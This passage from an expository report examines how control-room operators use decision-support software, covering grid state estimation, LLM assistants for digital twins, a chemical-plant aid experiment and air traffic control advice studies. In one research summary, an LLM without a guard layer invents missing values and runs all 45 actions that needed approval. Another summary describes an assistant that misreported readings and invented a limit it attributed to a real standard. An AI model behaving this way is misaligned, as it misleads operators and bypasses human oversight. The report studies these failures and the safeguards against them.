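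Operators had about 36 minutes to act. The grid could withstand any single failure until 15:05, and by 15:41 the third line had failed. The task force simulated cutting off 500 and then 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. It concluded that this might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line, which started the cascade.

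The operators had the authority to cut off customers but did not, because they either did not know or did not understand enough about the state of the grid. Working software might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses and ran none after a 597 MW generating unit failed at 13:31.

Operators also lost time questioning an unusual request. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of relief for the overloaded Star–South Canton line by cutting scheduled power transfers. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators tried to find out why this one was so large. The line shut down six minutes after the request. The investigators calculated that the relief would hardly have reduced the overload, so the delay did little harm.

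### How residuals reveal a mismatch

A state estimator can measure how badly its model fits. For every meter it calculates a residual, as for the pressure sensor on the cooling pump. It then chooses the state of the grid that makes the residuals as small as possible overall. In the standard method, that is the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ² is the variance of the meter's errors. Dividing by the variance gives accurate meters more weight than poor ones.

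Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters read 100 MW on the incoming line and 60 MW on each outgoing line, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW. A substation loses almost no power, so the readings cannot all be right if they show 100 MW entering and 120 MW leaving.

If a and b are the two outgoing flows, the incoming flow must be a + b, and the estimator minimises

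J = [(100 − a − b)² + (60 − a)² + (60 − b)²] / 4

The minimum is at a = b = 53.3, which makes the incoming flow 106.7 MW. The best fit therefore moves every reading by 6.7 MW, and J = 3 × 6.67² / 4 = 33.3.

To judge whether 33.3 is large, the software compares it with the values that ordinary meter noise would produce. With three readings and two unknown flows, one reading is left over as a check. With one spare reading, noise alone pushes J above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. 33.3 is far above that, so something is wrong.

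The test does not show what is wrong. All three residuals are the same size, so any of the meters could be at fault. The meters could also all be right and the map wrong. The readings would balance exactly if a second incoming line, which the map shows as out of service, were bringing in 20 MW. MISO's engineers were in a similar position after 14:40. They could tell that the model did not fit, but they needed outside information to find out why.

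More meters help identify the faulty one. If another meter at the far end of the incoming line reads 120 MW, the best fit becomes 112 MW coming in and 56 MW going out on each line, and J is 60, against a threshold of 5.99 for two spare readings. The residuals now differ: −12 MW for the original incoming meter, 8 MW for the new one and 4 MW for each of the outgoing meters. Software usually scales each residual by its normal size at that point in the network, then flags the meter with the largest result. Here that is still the original incoming meter, and the other three readings agree exactly with one another.

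This procedure can go wrong when two meters share a fault. Suppose the true incoming flow is 120 MW, but both incoming meters read 100 because someone entered the same wrong scaling factor for each. Because these two readings agree, the largest residuals belong to the two outgoing meters, which are correct. If the software discards one of those, J falls to zero because the remaining readings perfectly fit a wrong model, with 100 MW coming in and 60 and 40 MW going out.

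An operator therefore needs more from a residual test than a pass or fail result. A large J is a good reason to doubt every forecast that depends on the model. A list of the largest residuals suggests where to look first, and a list of the readings the software rejected may reveal a case like the last one. The operator still needs independent evidence, such as MISO's telephone call to PJM, to settle whether the model matches the grid.

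### A choice of plans

Control rooms now have software that suggests actions as well as software that estimates the state of the grid. One common problem is congestion, when a line is due to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can relieve it at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations, which sends some of the power along other routes. Good combinations of switches are hard to find by hand, because even 20 two-position switches allow more than a million combinations.

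*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that searches for such combinations up to a day ahead. The Dutch grid operator TenneT developed it with partners and uses it in a control room. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), results from the tool show that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

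GridOptions offers several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators might compare them on measures like those in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with a TenneT co-author. It scores day-ahead plans on four measures: the highest load on any line after a single failure, the number of switching actions, how far the layout departs from the usual one, and for how long.

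For example, plan A might keep every line below 88 per cent of its limit but need five switching actions and leave the grid in an unusual layout for eight hours. Plan B might need one action and last two hours, but let one line reach 97 per cent. An operator who knows that a switch used in plan A has been sticking can choose plan B. If the software had recommended only plan A, the operator would have had to accept it or start again without help.

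*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* presents this as a way to use the operator's expertise and reduce both overreliance and needless rejection. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it on operators. The operators keep full control, since the tool only makes suggestions and people carry out the switching. They also have hours to compare the plans, whereas FirstEnergy's staff had minutes.

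As with the warehouse twin's simulations, comparing the plans helps less with errors in the model, because all the plans rely on the same map and the same forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. The framework paper lists uncertainty estimates among the features that GridOptions still needs. Without them, an operator cannot tell whether 97 per cent means 96 to 98 or 90 to 104, and in the second case plan B might overload the line.

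The paper also proposes letting operators enter their own plan to compare with the tool's, and warning them when the tool recommends an action for the first time. Both could help operators notice something strange.

Explanations can also go from the operator to the software. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed layouts and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software. Each refusal can reveal something the model leaves out, such as a working practice that no meter records.

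### An assistant that may not write its own figures

A newer idea is to let operators question a twin in ordinary language. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built such an assistant for a twin of the Greek transmission grid. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Language models write fluently but sometimes make up figures, so the researchers placed a layer of ordinary software between the language model and everything else. An answer takes five steps:

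1. The operator asks a question, such as how high demand rose yesterday.
2. The language model picks one of nine approved tools and fills in the details, such as the date.
3. The layer checks the request, and the twin or its database produces the result.
4. The layer gives the language model a summary in which every figure has a label, such as F1. The language model writes an answer that refers to the labels.
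5. The layer replaces each label with the figure, its unit and its time, and adds the source. If the language model has typed a number of its own, the layer withholds the text and shows a standard summary of the results.

Three of the assistant's nine tools need the operator's approval before they run. One simulates the loss of lines and two start new forecasts. These tools only run calculations, and the assistant has no tool that switches anything on the real grid. Each approval covers a single request and expires after five minutes by default. The researchers connect the approval step to European rules on human oversight, which cover safety components in electricity supply.

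The assistant was tested on a fixed set of 118 tasks, with the layer in place and with parts of it removed. An answer passed if the stored results or the details of the request supported every figure in it.

| Set-up | Answers in which every figure was traceable |
|---|---|
| Full layer | 199 of 199 |
| No summaries and no final check on figures | 123 of 132 |
| No layer at all | 107 of 273 (39.2 per cent) |

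The middle row comes from numerical questions only, so the three rates are not strictly comparable. The rule about figures accounts for only part of the difference between the top and bottom rows. When the researchers removed the final check but kept the summaries, only one unsupported answer in 132 got through. When they removed everything, the language model also lost the labels and the limits on what it could run. In 30 runs with missing data, it answered with invented values instead of reporting the gap. It also ran all 45 requests that should have waited for approval.

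No operators took part in these tests, and a script approved requests automatically in their place. The results show that the software waits for approval, but not whether a person would read the request closely enough to refuse a bad one.

A traceable figure can also fail to answer the question asked. In the main test, the language model chose the wrong tool or details in 11 of 310 routine runs. It once gave forecast generation when asked for forecast demand, and once gave solar power when asked about wind. Some answers were for the wrong day or hour. Every figure in these answers came from a real result and counted as traceable. The answers also named their source, so a careful reader could catch the mistake, but Mylonas and colleagues have not yet found out whether operators do.

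A deeper problem is that the twin calculates the flows on power lines without fitting them to measurements from those lines, so it gives no residuals like those in the substation example. To simulate a given hour, the software divides the country's total demand equally among the 20 points in the model where customers draw power. If demand is 6,000 MW, each point gets 300 MW, whether it stands for a big city or a rural district. The software treats each type of generation in a similar way, and then calculates the flows. Mylonas and colleagues cite earlier work for the accuracy of the twin's calculations. But an operator who reads that a line is at 80 per cent of its limit can trace the figure to a calculation and still not know whether the real line is near that level.

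France's grid operator, RTE, is exploring a related approach for planning studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes language models that break a question into steps and run RTE's simulation software. An expert approves the plan before the work starts, and the system can export the calculation as a program that someone else can check and rerun. Picault and Goubet plan to study how people use the system but have not yet reported results.

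### An assistant that people have tried

The closest evidence about users comes from a digital twin of a building. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (Messi, Pärn and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant added to a twin of a laboratory at New York University Abu Dhabi. The twin combines a three-dimensional model of the room with live readings of temperature, noise and air quality. Users can open charts and click on objects in the model, or they can ask the assistant, which also changes the display as it answers, for instance by opening the relevant chart.

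In July 2026, 42 people used the ordinary version and 43 others used the version with the assistant. Most were students with little experience of digital twins. Each had to find the worst air-quality readings in a given week, measure a light fitting and two doors in the model, and identify a faulty sensor.

| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for all three tasks | 947 seconds | 641 seconds | Yes |
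| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 40.4 | 24.7 | Yes |
| Share of answers correct | 71% | 84% | No |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 66.9 | 74.1 | No |

The last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after correction for testing four outcomes. The gain in accuracy narrowly missed significance, but it may still be real, because a study of this size could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

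The results could have other explanations. Participants were not assigned to groups at random. The first group took part on 6 and 7 July and the second on 9 and 10 July. The analysis excluded about half of the responses in each group, mostly because they were incomplete. The ordinary version averaged sensor data over one hour and the new version over six, so the two groups did not see quite the same readings. The researchers also introduced the assistant, the changing display and a list of suggested questions at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown.

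Users' comments suggest that the assistant replaced some difficulties with others. People who used the ordinary version struggled to find the right controls, while those who used the assistant complained that it lost track of the conversation and that they had to word their questions very precisely. Those with the assistant liked seeing a chart beside the answer, which let them check it.

Finding the faulty sensor is the task closest to an operator's problem. The median time for this task fell from 173 to 111 seconds, and the share of correct answers rose. But the instructions told participants that a sensor was faulty, whereas FirstEnergy's operators needed to suspect a fault themselves. The platform also marks in red any sensor that has sent nothing for 24 hours, but this does not help with one that keeps sending wrong values.

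The researchers' development notes show that a fluent answer can be misleading. At first they used the language model to check whether a reading was within the recommended limits. It once reported that the level of airborne chemicals was 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8, when the actual reading was 1.25 and the limit was 0.102. It also described an air-quality score of 0 as a sign of low pollution, when 0 is the worst possible score. When the researchers instructed it to cite a source for every limit, it invented another limit and attributed it to a real standard. They then moved the comparison into ordinary code, much as Mylonas and colleagues did with their figures.

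### Can a fluent answer expose a wrong model?

Assistants like these can make checking much faster. After 15:08 on the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting correct data on its lines. An operator who asked a good assistant "Which of our major lines are out of service?" could have learned within seconds that the Harding–Chamberlin line was out. Without alarms, operators had to search many separate screens, some of which at times took nearly a minute to refresh.

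But the operator would have needed a reason to ask, and the answers to some questions would have been falsely reassuring. AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had shut down and come back, an event that FirstEnergy's software had not logged. If the operator had asked an assistant about that line, it might have replied that the line was in service and that the log showed no interruption. Both statements would have been true and traceable, and they would have made the call easier to dismiss.

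MISO's case is worse for the assistant because the fault lay in the model's map of the grid. Suppose someone there had asked at 15:10 what would happen if Hanna–Juniper failed. An assistant connected to the line-monitoring tool would have answered that nothing would overload. It could have cited the tool, the time and the exact figures, and the layer that Mylonas and colleagues built would have passed the answer. That layer guards against a language model misreporting the twin's output, but it cannot detect a mismatch between the twin and the grid.

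An assistant could do better by reporting on the model along with its answer. At 15:10 it might have added that the state estimator had found no valid solution since 13:00, and that nobody had confirmed the status of Stuart–Atlanta. The Greek assistant already attaches a warning when data are incomplete or implausible, so it could also attach this kind of warning if the twin calculates residuals. The warning should appear even when nobody has asked a question.

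Neither user studies nor software tests have yet shown whether people would act on such warnings. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare work with and without the assistant in a simulated control room. Among other things, they will measure whether operators notice when the twin is right but the assistant has read from the wrong source. In an experiment closer to the events of 2003, the twin would wrongly show a failed line as in service. Researchers would not tell the operators, and would count how many find the error with the assistant and how many without it.

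## A simulated chemical plant: faster responses and weaker awareness

The people who tried the building assistant knew from their instructions that a sensor was faulty. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a simulated chemical plant in which faults appeared while participants were running it. Some participants had software that diagnosed the fault and advised them what to do. They responded sooner to two of the three faults than participants without the software, but answered researchers' questions about the state of the plant less well.

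The plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, including some that do not matter. Two of the three faults affect the tank that stores the methanol. Nitrogen flows into the tank to maintain the pressure as a pump draws methanol out. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls, air can get in and form a flammable mixture, and the tank may eventually implode.

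The aid is close to being a digital twin. It takes in the plant's readings, forecasts the next ten minutes and advises the operator, who carries out every action. However, the plant is simulated, and the aid's model comes mostly from physical equations. Only the component that fine-tunes the advice learned from experience.

### How the aid reaches its advice

The aid detects faults with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities. Some readings normally go together, such as "automatic control is on" and "nitrogen is flowing at the usual rate". The aid looks for readings that do not fit together, using this measure of conflict:

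conf = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the readings occurring together if they were independent, and the denominator is the probability of the same combination as calculated by the network. A result above zero means that the readings conflict.

Suppose automatic control is on 90 per cent of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and the two occur together 1 per cent of the time. The measure is then log(0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01) = log 4.5, or about 1.5, so the aid flags a conflict. It then tests whether a fault would explain the readings. If the nitrogen control fails 1 per cent of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.9 per cent of the time, the measure falls to log(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.009), or about −3. Including the fault removes the conflict, so the aid diagnoses a failed control.

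Like a residual, this measure can mislead if a sensor is faulty. For the tank, the aid covers only a failed control or a failed nitrogen supply, so if the flow meter wrongly read low, it might show that a working control had failed.

To choose an action, the aid uses an influence diagram, which adds possible actions and the costs of their outcomes to the network. It calculates the tank's pressure from the mass of nitrogen and the volume it fills. If pumping enlarges that volume by 1 per cent and no nitrogen enters, the pressure falls by about 1 per cent, for instance from 101,900 to 100,900 pascals. That is already below the range of 101,200 to 102,600 that the model treats as safe. The diagram repeats such calculations over ten steps of one minute each, and looks for the action a with the highest expected utility:

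EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

Here h is a possible outcome and U is its value, which is negative for an accident. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If one action left a 20 per cent chance of an explosion and another a 1 per cent chance, their expected utilities would be −$200,000 and −$10,000, and the aid would recommend the second.

The diagram divides each quantity into ranges, because finer divisions make its probability tables grow quickly. A table that links three quantities has 1,000 entries with 10 ranges each and 8,000 with 20. The diagram can therefore give a recommended nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, but not an exact figure. A reinforcement-learning agent, trained to bring the plant back to its target, supplies that figure. If it falls outside the diagram's range, the aid discards it and shows only the range. This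 check stops large errors by the agent, though any figure between 4 and 7 would pass.

### From a failed control to 5.6 cubic metres an hour

In the first scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen fails one minute after the start.

1. The flow drops below its usual 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour, and the pressure in the tank starts to fall.
2. The aid finds that the low flow conflicts with the automatic control being on.
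3. It tests the explanation that the control has failed, and the conflict disappears.
4. The influence diagram compares actions over the next ten minutes. The best is to switch to manual control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.
5. The agent proposes 5.6. This lies within the range, so the aid passes it on.

The operator saw the result in a suggestion box, on the same screen as the alarm list, the written procedures and a graph of production. The box gave:

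- the fault
- its possible consequences
- the steps to take, in a shorter form than the full procedure
- the exact setting, 5.6 cubic metres an hour

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same research programme, the advice could appear before the first alarm. A button beside it blinked when the advice changed.

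So the operator learned what was wrong, what it could lead to and what to do. The box did not give a contrastive explanation, such as why the flow should be 5.6 when 4 is normal. The tank probably needs the extra nitrogen to regain lost pressure. An operator who did not realise this might leave the flow at 5.6 for too long.

### Three faults, with and without the aid

The experiment had 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering; 23 worked without the aid and 25 with it. They belonged to a larger study of 92 people in four groups, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. Participants had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, and each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Both groups could look up the full procedure for every alarm on the screen.

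In the second scenario, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The aid first attributes the problem to the control, as before, but the conflict is still there ten seconds later, so it changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and until then the operator has to slow the pump so that the pressure falls more slowly.

In the third scenario, the control of some cooling water fails and many alarms go off at once. Operators cannot repair the fault from the control room, so they have to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Meanwhile, they have to keep the reactor from overheating.

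The researchers measured reaction time, which is how long the operator took to switch the failed control from automatic to manual. They also measured response time, which is how long the operator took to make the main correction, such as setting the right nitrogen flow or switching to the backup. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the aid had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

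| Scenario | Average time | Without aid | With aid | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nitrogen control | Reaction | 276 s | 107 s | < 0.01 |
| | Response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 s | 63 s | < 0.01 |
| | Response | 361 s | 155 s | < 0.01 |
| 3. Cooling control | Reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the improvements in the first two scenarios significant, but the response time in the first narrowly misses the significance threshold. The gain in reaction time is large in both. That gain may not have mattered much in the first scenario, where the goal was to keep the pressure from reaching a safety switch for seven minutes after the first alarm, according to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). Even the group without the aid set the flow, on average, less than six minutes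 after the fault began.

The third scenario shows no clear gain. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the researchers define response time in this scenario as how long the operator kept the temperature under control. If the figures above use that definition, the shorter time with the aid is the worse result.

The flood of alarms probably explains part of this. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the aid followed its settings less accurately once the alarms piled up.

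### Two measures of awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. One was the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which they asked three questions during each scenario without pausing the plant and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The two groups did not get the same questions, as this paraphrase shows.

| Score | Question without the aid | Question with the aid | Score with the aid |
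|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which alarm should you check first, and why? | What is the decision aid about? | Lower |
| Planning | Why is this alarm on, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
| Intervention | What will change now that you have done this, and why? | The same | Lower |

The overall score was also lower with the aid. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the aid, while those who worked through the full procedure took longer but understood the situation better. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people less prepared to take over.

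The different questions make the comparison less reliable. Choosing between two alarms tests knowledge of the plant, but describing the suggestion mostly tests whether someone has read it. Most participants answered at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but those with the aid answered straight after particular actions, the first time as early as the second minute, so they had less time to understand the fault. The researchers who scored the answers also knew who had the aid.

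The third question gives the best evidence because its wording was the same for both groups. It tested whether people could predict the effect of their own action, and prediction is the highest of Endsley's three levels of awareness. People who had typed in 5.6 because it was the value recommended in the box were apparently less able to explain what it would do. An operator who cannot predict the effect of an intervention may not notice when it fails to work.

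The other measure was a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which participants filled in after each scenario. They rated ten items, and the researchers combined the ratings as

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how much attention the situation required and supply is how much the person had to give. Someone with 15 points for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply would score 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items.

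This result is compatible with the answers to the live questions, because the questionnaire records how aware people feel, and a person who has misunderstood the fault can still give a high rating. If the live questions measured awareness accurately, people with the aid understood less without noticing, and so had no reason to look further.

### Frustration fell, but overall workload did not

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their main measure does not support this. They used NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. The overall index did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration did, and it was lower with the aid (p = 0.02). One result of that size among six tests could be chance, although people may plausibly feel less frustrated when they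 know what to do next.

The researchers also point to a lower heart rate. This difference was at the threshold of significance in one statistical test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09). The data came from 31 people, and the analysis did not adjust for differences in their normal heart rates. Skin temperature and sweating, which the same watches recorded, showed no significant difference.

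### Advice, early warning or explanation?

The experiment compared working with the aid to working without it. The aid combined an early warning, a diagnosis, a shorter list of steps and an exact setting, and any of these could have made people faster. The warning alone might account for much of the gain in reaction time, since it let people start before the first alarm. To find out what the explanation contributed, the researchers would need another group that received the same steps and setting at the same moment but wasn't told about the fault and its consequences.

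Abbas and colleagues found that, among people who used the aid, those who rated it as easier to understand also tended to score higher on the live questions. This correlation cannot show that the explanations improved awareness, because people who understood the plant better may have found the advice easier to follow. It also was not among the correlations that remained significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

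The experiment also could not measure overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice, because the researchers planned no case in which the aid was mistaken, apart from the brief misdiagnosis in the second scenario. They had built the aid for exactly these faults. They considered a model of the whole plant infeasible and made a separate one for the third scenario. In a real control room, faults would sometimes occur that the aid's model does not contain, and the operator would then need the awareness that the live questions tested.

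Not everyone with the aid used it. Amazu and colleagues observed in their account of the lessons learnt that many people preferred the written procedures and several did not notice the aid's suggestions at first. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two disagreed, and gave up on the aid. People also abandoned correct advice because they could not tell whether their actions were working. A message confirming that the pressure had begun to rise might have kept them following the advice.

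### Faster reactions did not mean fewer failures

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, returned to the larger experiment to find out which kinds of behaviour predict a correct response to an alarm. They used records that a real control room could collect without cameras or sensors on the operators, such as the number of alarms, the time of each action and the number of plant diagrams opened. The analysis covered 87 people in four groups:

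1. Paper procedures, with all alarms in the same colour
2. Paper procedures, with alarms coloured by priority
3. Procedures on the screen, with coloured alarms
4. The decision aid, with everything that group 3 had

Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of adding the aid. In the two nitrogen scenarios, the pressure recovered sooner and fewer alarms went off with the aid. In the second scenario the consequences were also less severe. But the share of people who failed did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios.

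The researchers then built two statistical models to predict failure. A Bayesian network classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability, classified 86 per cent correctly. Always predicting success would have been right in about 72 per cent of cases.

Both models relied most on the scenario and the number of alarms. A failing plant sets off more alarms, so their number is partly a result of failure and may be less useful as an early warning than it appears here. Reaction time, which the aid improved most and most clearly, was not useful in either model, so that improvement is little help in predicting whether operators will succeed.

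The models also estimated the chance of success for each group.

| Scenario | Bayesian network: without aid | With aid | Logistic regression: without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 86% | 91% | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 36% | 31% | 43% | 45% |

Success was nearly certain in the first scenario, so the aid had almost no room to improve it. In the third, the models give conflicting results on whether the aid helped or harmed. Colouring the alarms by priority, a simpler change, had a clearer effect there. It significantly reduced failures compared with leaving them all white, and the Bayesian network estimated the chance of success at 52 per cent for group 2, which had coloured alarms, and 22 per cent for group 1, which did not. With dozens of alarms going off, people may have gained more from knowing which one mattered than from detailed advice about what to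 do.

When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires to the logistic regression, the self-ratings of awareness and workload helped to predict failure, but the live-question score did not. The self-ratings may still not be the better measure of awareness, because people gave them after the scenario had ended. During testing, the researchers had added a message at the end of each run that told participants whether they had succeeded. People who had just learned that they had failed may well have rated their understanding lower.

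Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict failure second by second in the third scenario, with a reported accuracy of 95.8 per cent. The model sorts plant readings and operator actions into three hidden states, one of which appeared only in runs that ended in failure. The researchers identified that state by checking which operators had failed, so predicting the performance of new operators would be a harder test. They propose using such predictions to warn the operator or a supervisor, or to ask permission for the software to take over.

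### When to use the aid

Mietkiewicz and colleagues advise operators to use the aid when they are short of time, and otherwise to work through the ordinary procedure so that they understand the fault. By that rule, most participants in the first scenario could have managed with the procedure. The third scenario put people under the greatest pressure, and the aid brought no clear benefit there, so the rule has less support where it matters most.

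To apply the rule, operators also need to know how much time they have. The aid could help, because its model can estimate how close the plant is to an alarm threshold and when an event is likely. Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that showing all of this could overwhelm people, but a single figure, such as the minutes left before the tank reaches its safety limit, would let the operator choose which method to use.

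In their account of the lessons learnt, Amazu and colleagues recommend that the software not show its suggestions immediately. Operators would first rely on their own judgement and open the advice if they needed it. This might protect their awareness, but it would lose some of the speed that was the software's main benefit. One compromise would be to announce the fault immediately but show the recommended setting only when the operator asks for it.

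Mietkiewicz and colleagues also propose a what-if display, which could use the influence diagram's forecasts. For the failed nitrogen control, the display might plot the tank's pressure over the next ten minutes at 4, 5.6 and 7 cubic metres an hour. An operator could see that 4 keeps the pressure too low, that 5.6 restores it, and roughly when to turn the flow down again. This would address a question that people with the aid answered poorly, which was what their own action would change. It would also let operators check the diagnosis, because a pressure that did not follow the forecast would suggest the diagnosis was wrong.

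## Air traffic control: explained advice and AI agents judged in an airspace twin

The chemical-plant experiment could not show whether operators would reject wrong advice. Much of the research on air traffic control has the same gap, because it measures how readily controllers accept a computer's advice. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, instead has software agents control simulated aircraft. Instructors grade the agents as they would trainees, long before any agent handles real traffic.

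A controller of high-level traffic looks after one sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross while cruising, climbing or descending. The controller must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if their paths will break both limits at once. The controller resolves a conflict with a clearance, such as an instruction to fly a new heading or altitude. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts but do not suggest what to do.

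A controller usually has a few minutes to intervene. Two aircraft flying straight at each other, each at 450 knots, close 15 nautical miles a minute. If they start 80 miles apart at the same altitude, they will break the 5-mile separation limit in five minutes, and the turn that prevents this has to begin well before then.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers solve the same conflict in different ways. For example, one may turn the first aircraft behind the second, while another turns both a little. The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style. It recorded how 16 controllers solved a set of conflicts, then showed them some of their own solutions disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than advice in another style and responded to it faster, but still rejected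 it in 25 per cent of cases.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possibility was that controllers are inconsistent. Each participant solved the same conflict four times, and ten were consistent every time by at least one of four definitions. The definition matters a lot, because turning aircraft A behind B and turning B in front of A count as identical under a definition based on the resulting arrangement of the aircraft, but as opposites under another. MUFASA may have matched its advice to the wrong feature of a controller's style.

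A second possibility was prejudice against machines. The five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could not show a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer, although the two sets were identical.

The third possibility was that the display explained too little. The trainees used two displays, one of which showed more directly which aircraft ruled out which manoeuvres. They said this display made the reasons for the advice much easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both. All of these tests had too few participants to establish why controllers rejected their own solutions.

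### The MAHALO experiment

MAHALO, a later European project, varied the match and the explanation together. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised an invented sector in which software did the routine work, detected conflicts and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The controllers were in the loop because each proposal needed their response, although the simulator was not a twin of any real airspace. They could accept the heading, alter it or choose another manoeuvre, and in Sweden they could also reject the advice outright.

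The advice came in three kinds:

- Individual advice followed the controller's own habits.
- Group advice came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice came from software that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. It ignored the controllers' preferences.

There were also three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The highest added text giving the reason for the advice, including the intended distance between the two aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

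| Measure | Italy, conflict A | Italy, conflict B | Sweden, conflict A | Sweden, conflict B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Optimised advice usually accepted unchanged | No difference | Individual advice usually accepted unchanged | Individual and group advice usually accepted unchanged |
| Agreement (0 to 100) | Highest for optimised | Depended on the explanation | Lowest for group | Lowest for optimised |
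| Understanding (1 to 6) | No difference | No difference | Seemed lowest for group | Seemed lowest for optimised |
| Workload | No difference | Rose as the match weakened | No difference | No difference |
| Response time | No difference | No difference | Faster for individual than for group | No difference |

The statistical tests for acceptance and understanding compared all nine combinations at once, so they cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. The workload result is weak because no two kinds of advice differed significantly in pairwise comparisons.

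Individual advice did well in Sweden and badly in one of the Italian conflicts. Part of the reason is that the advice labelled "optimised" differed between the two countries. In Italy, it appeared early, called for a small turn and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it appeared more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles, more than many controllers wanted.

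The individual advice was also less personal than planned. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a network for one person, so the researchers built each personal model from patterns in that person's solutions. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction. In conflict A in Italy, they rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the advice meant to copy them.

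The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable when explanations were fuller. In conflict B in Italy, participants agreed more with group advice but less with the other two kinds when explanations were fuller.

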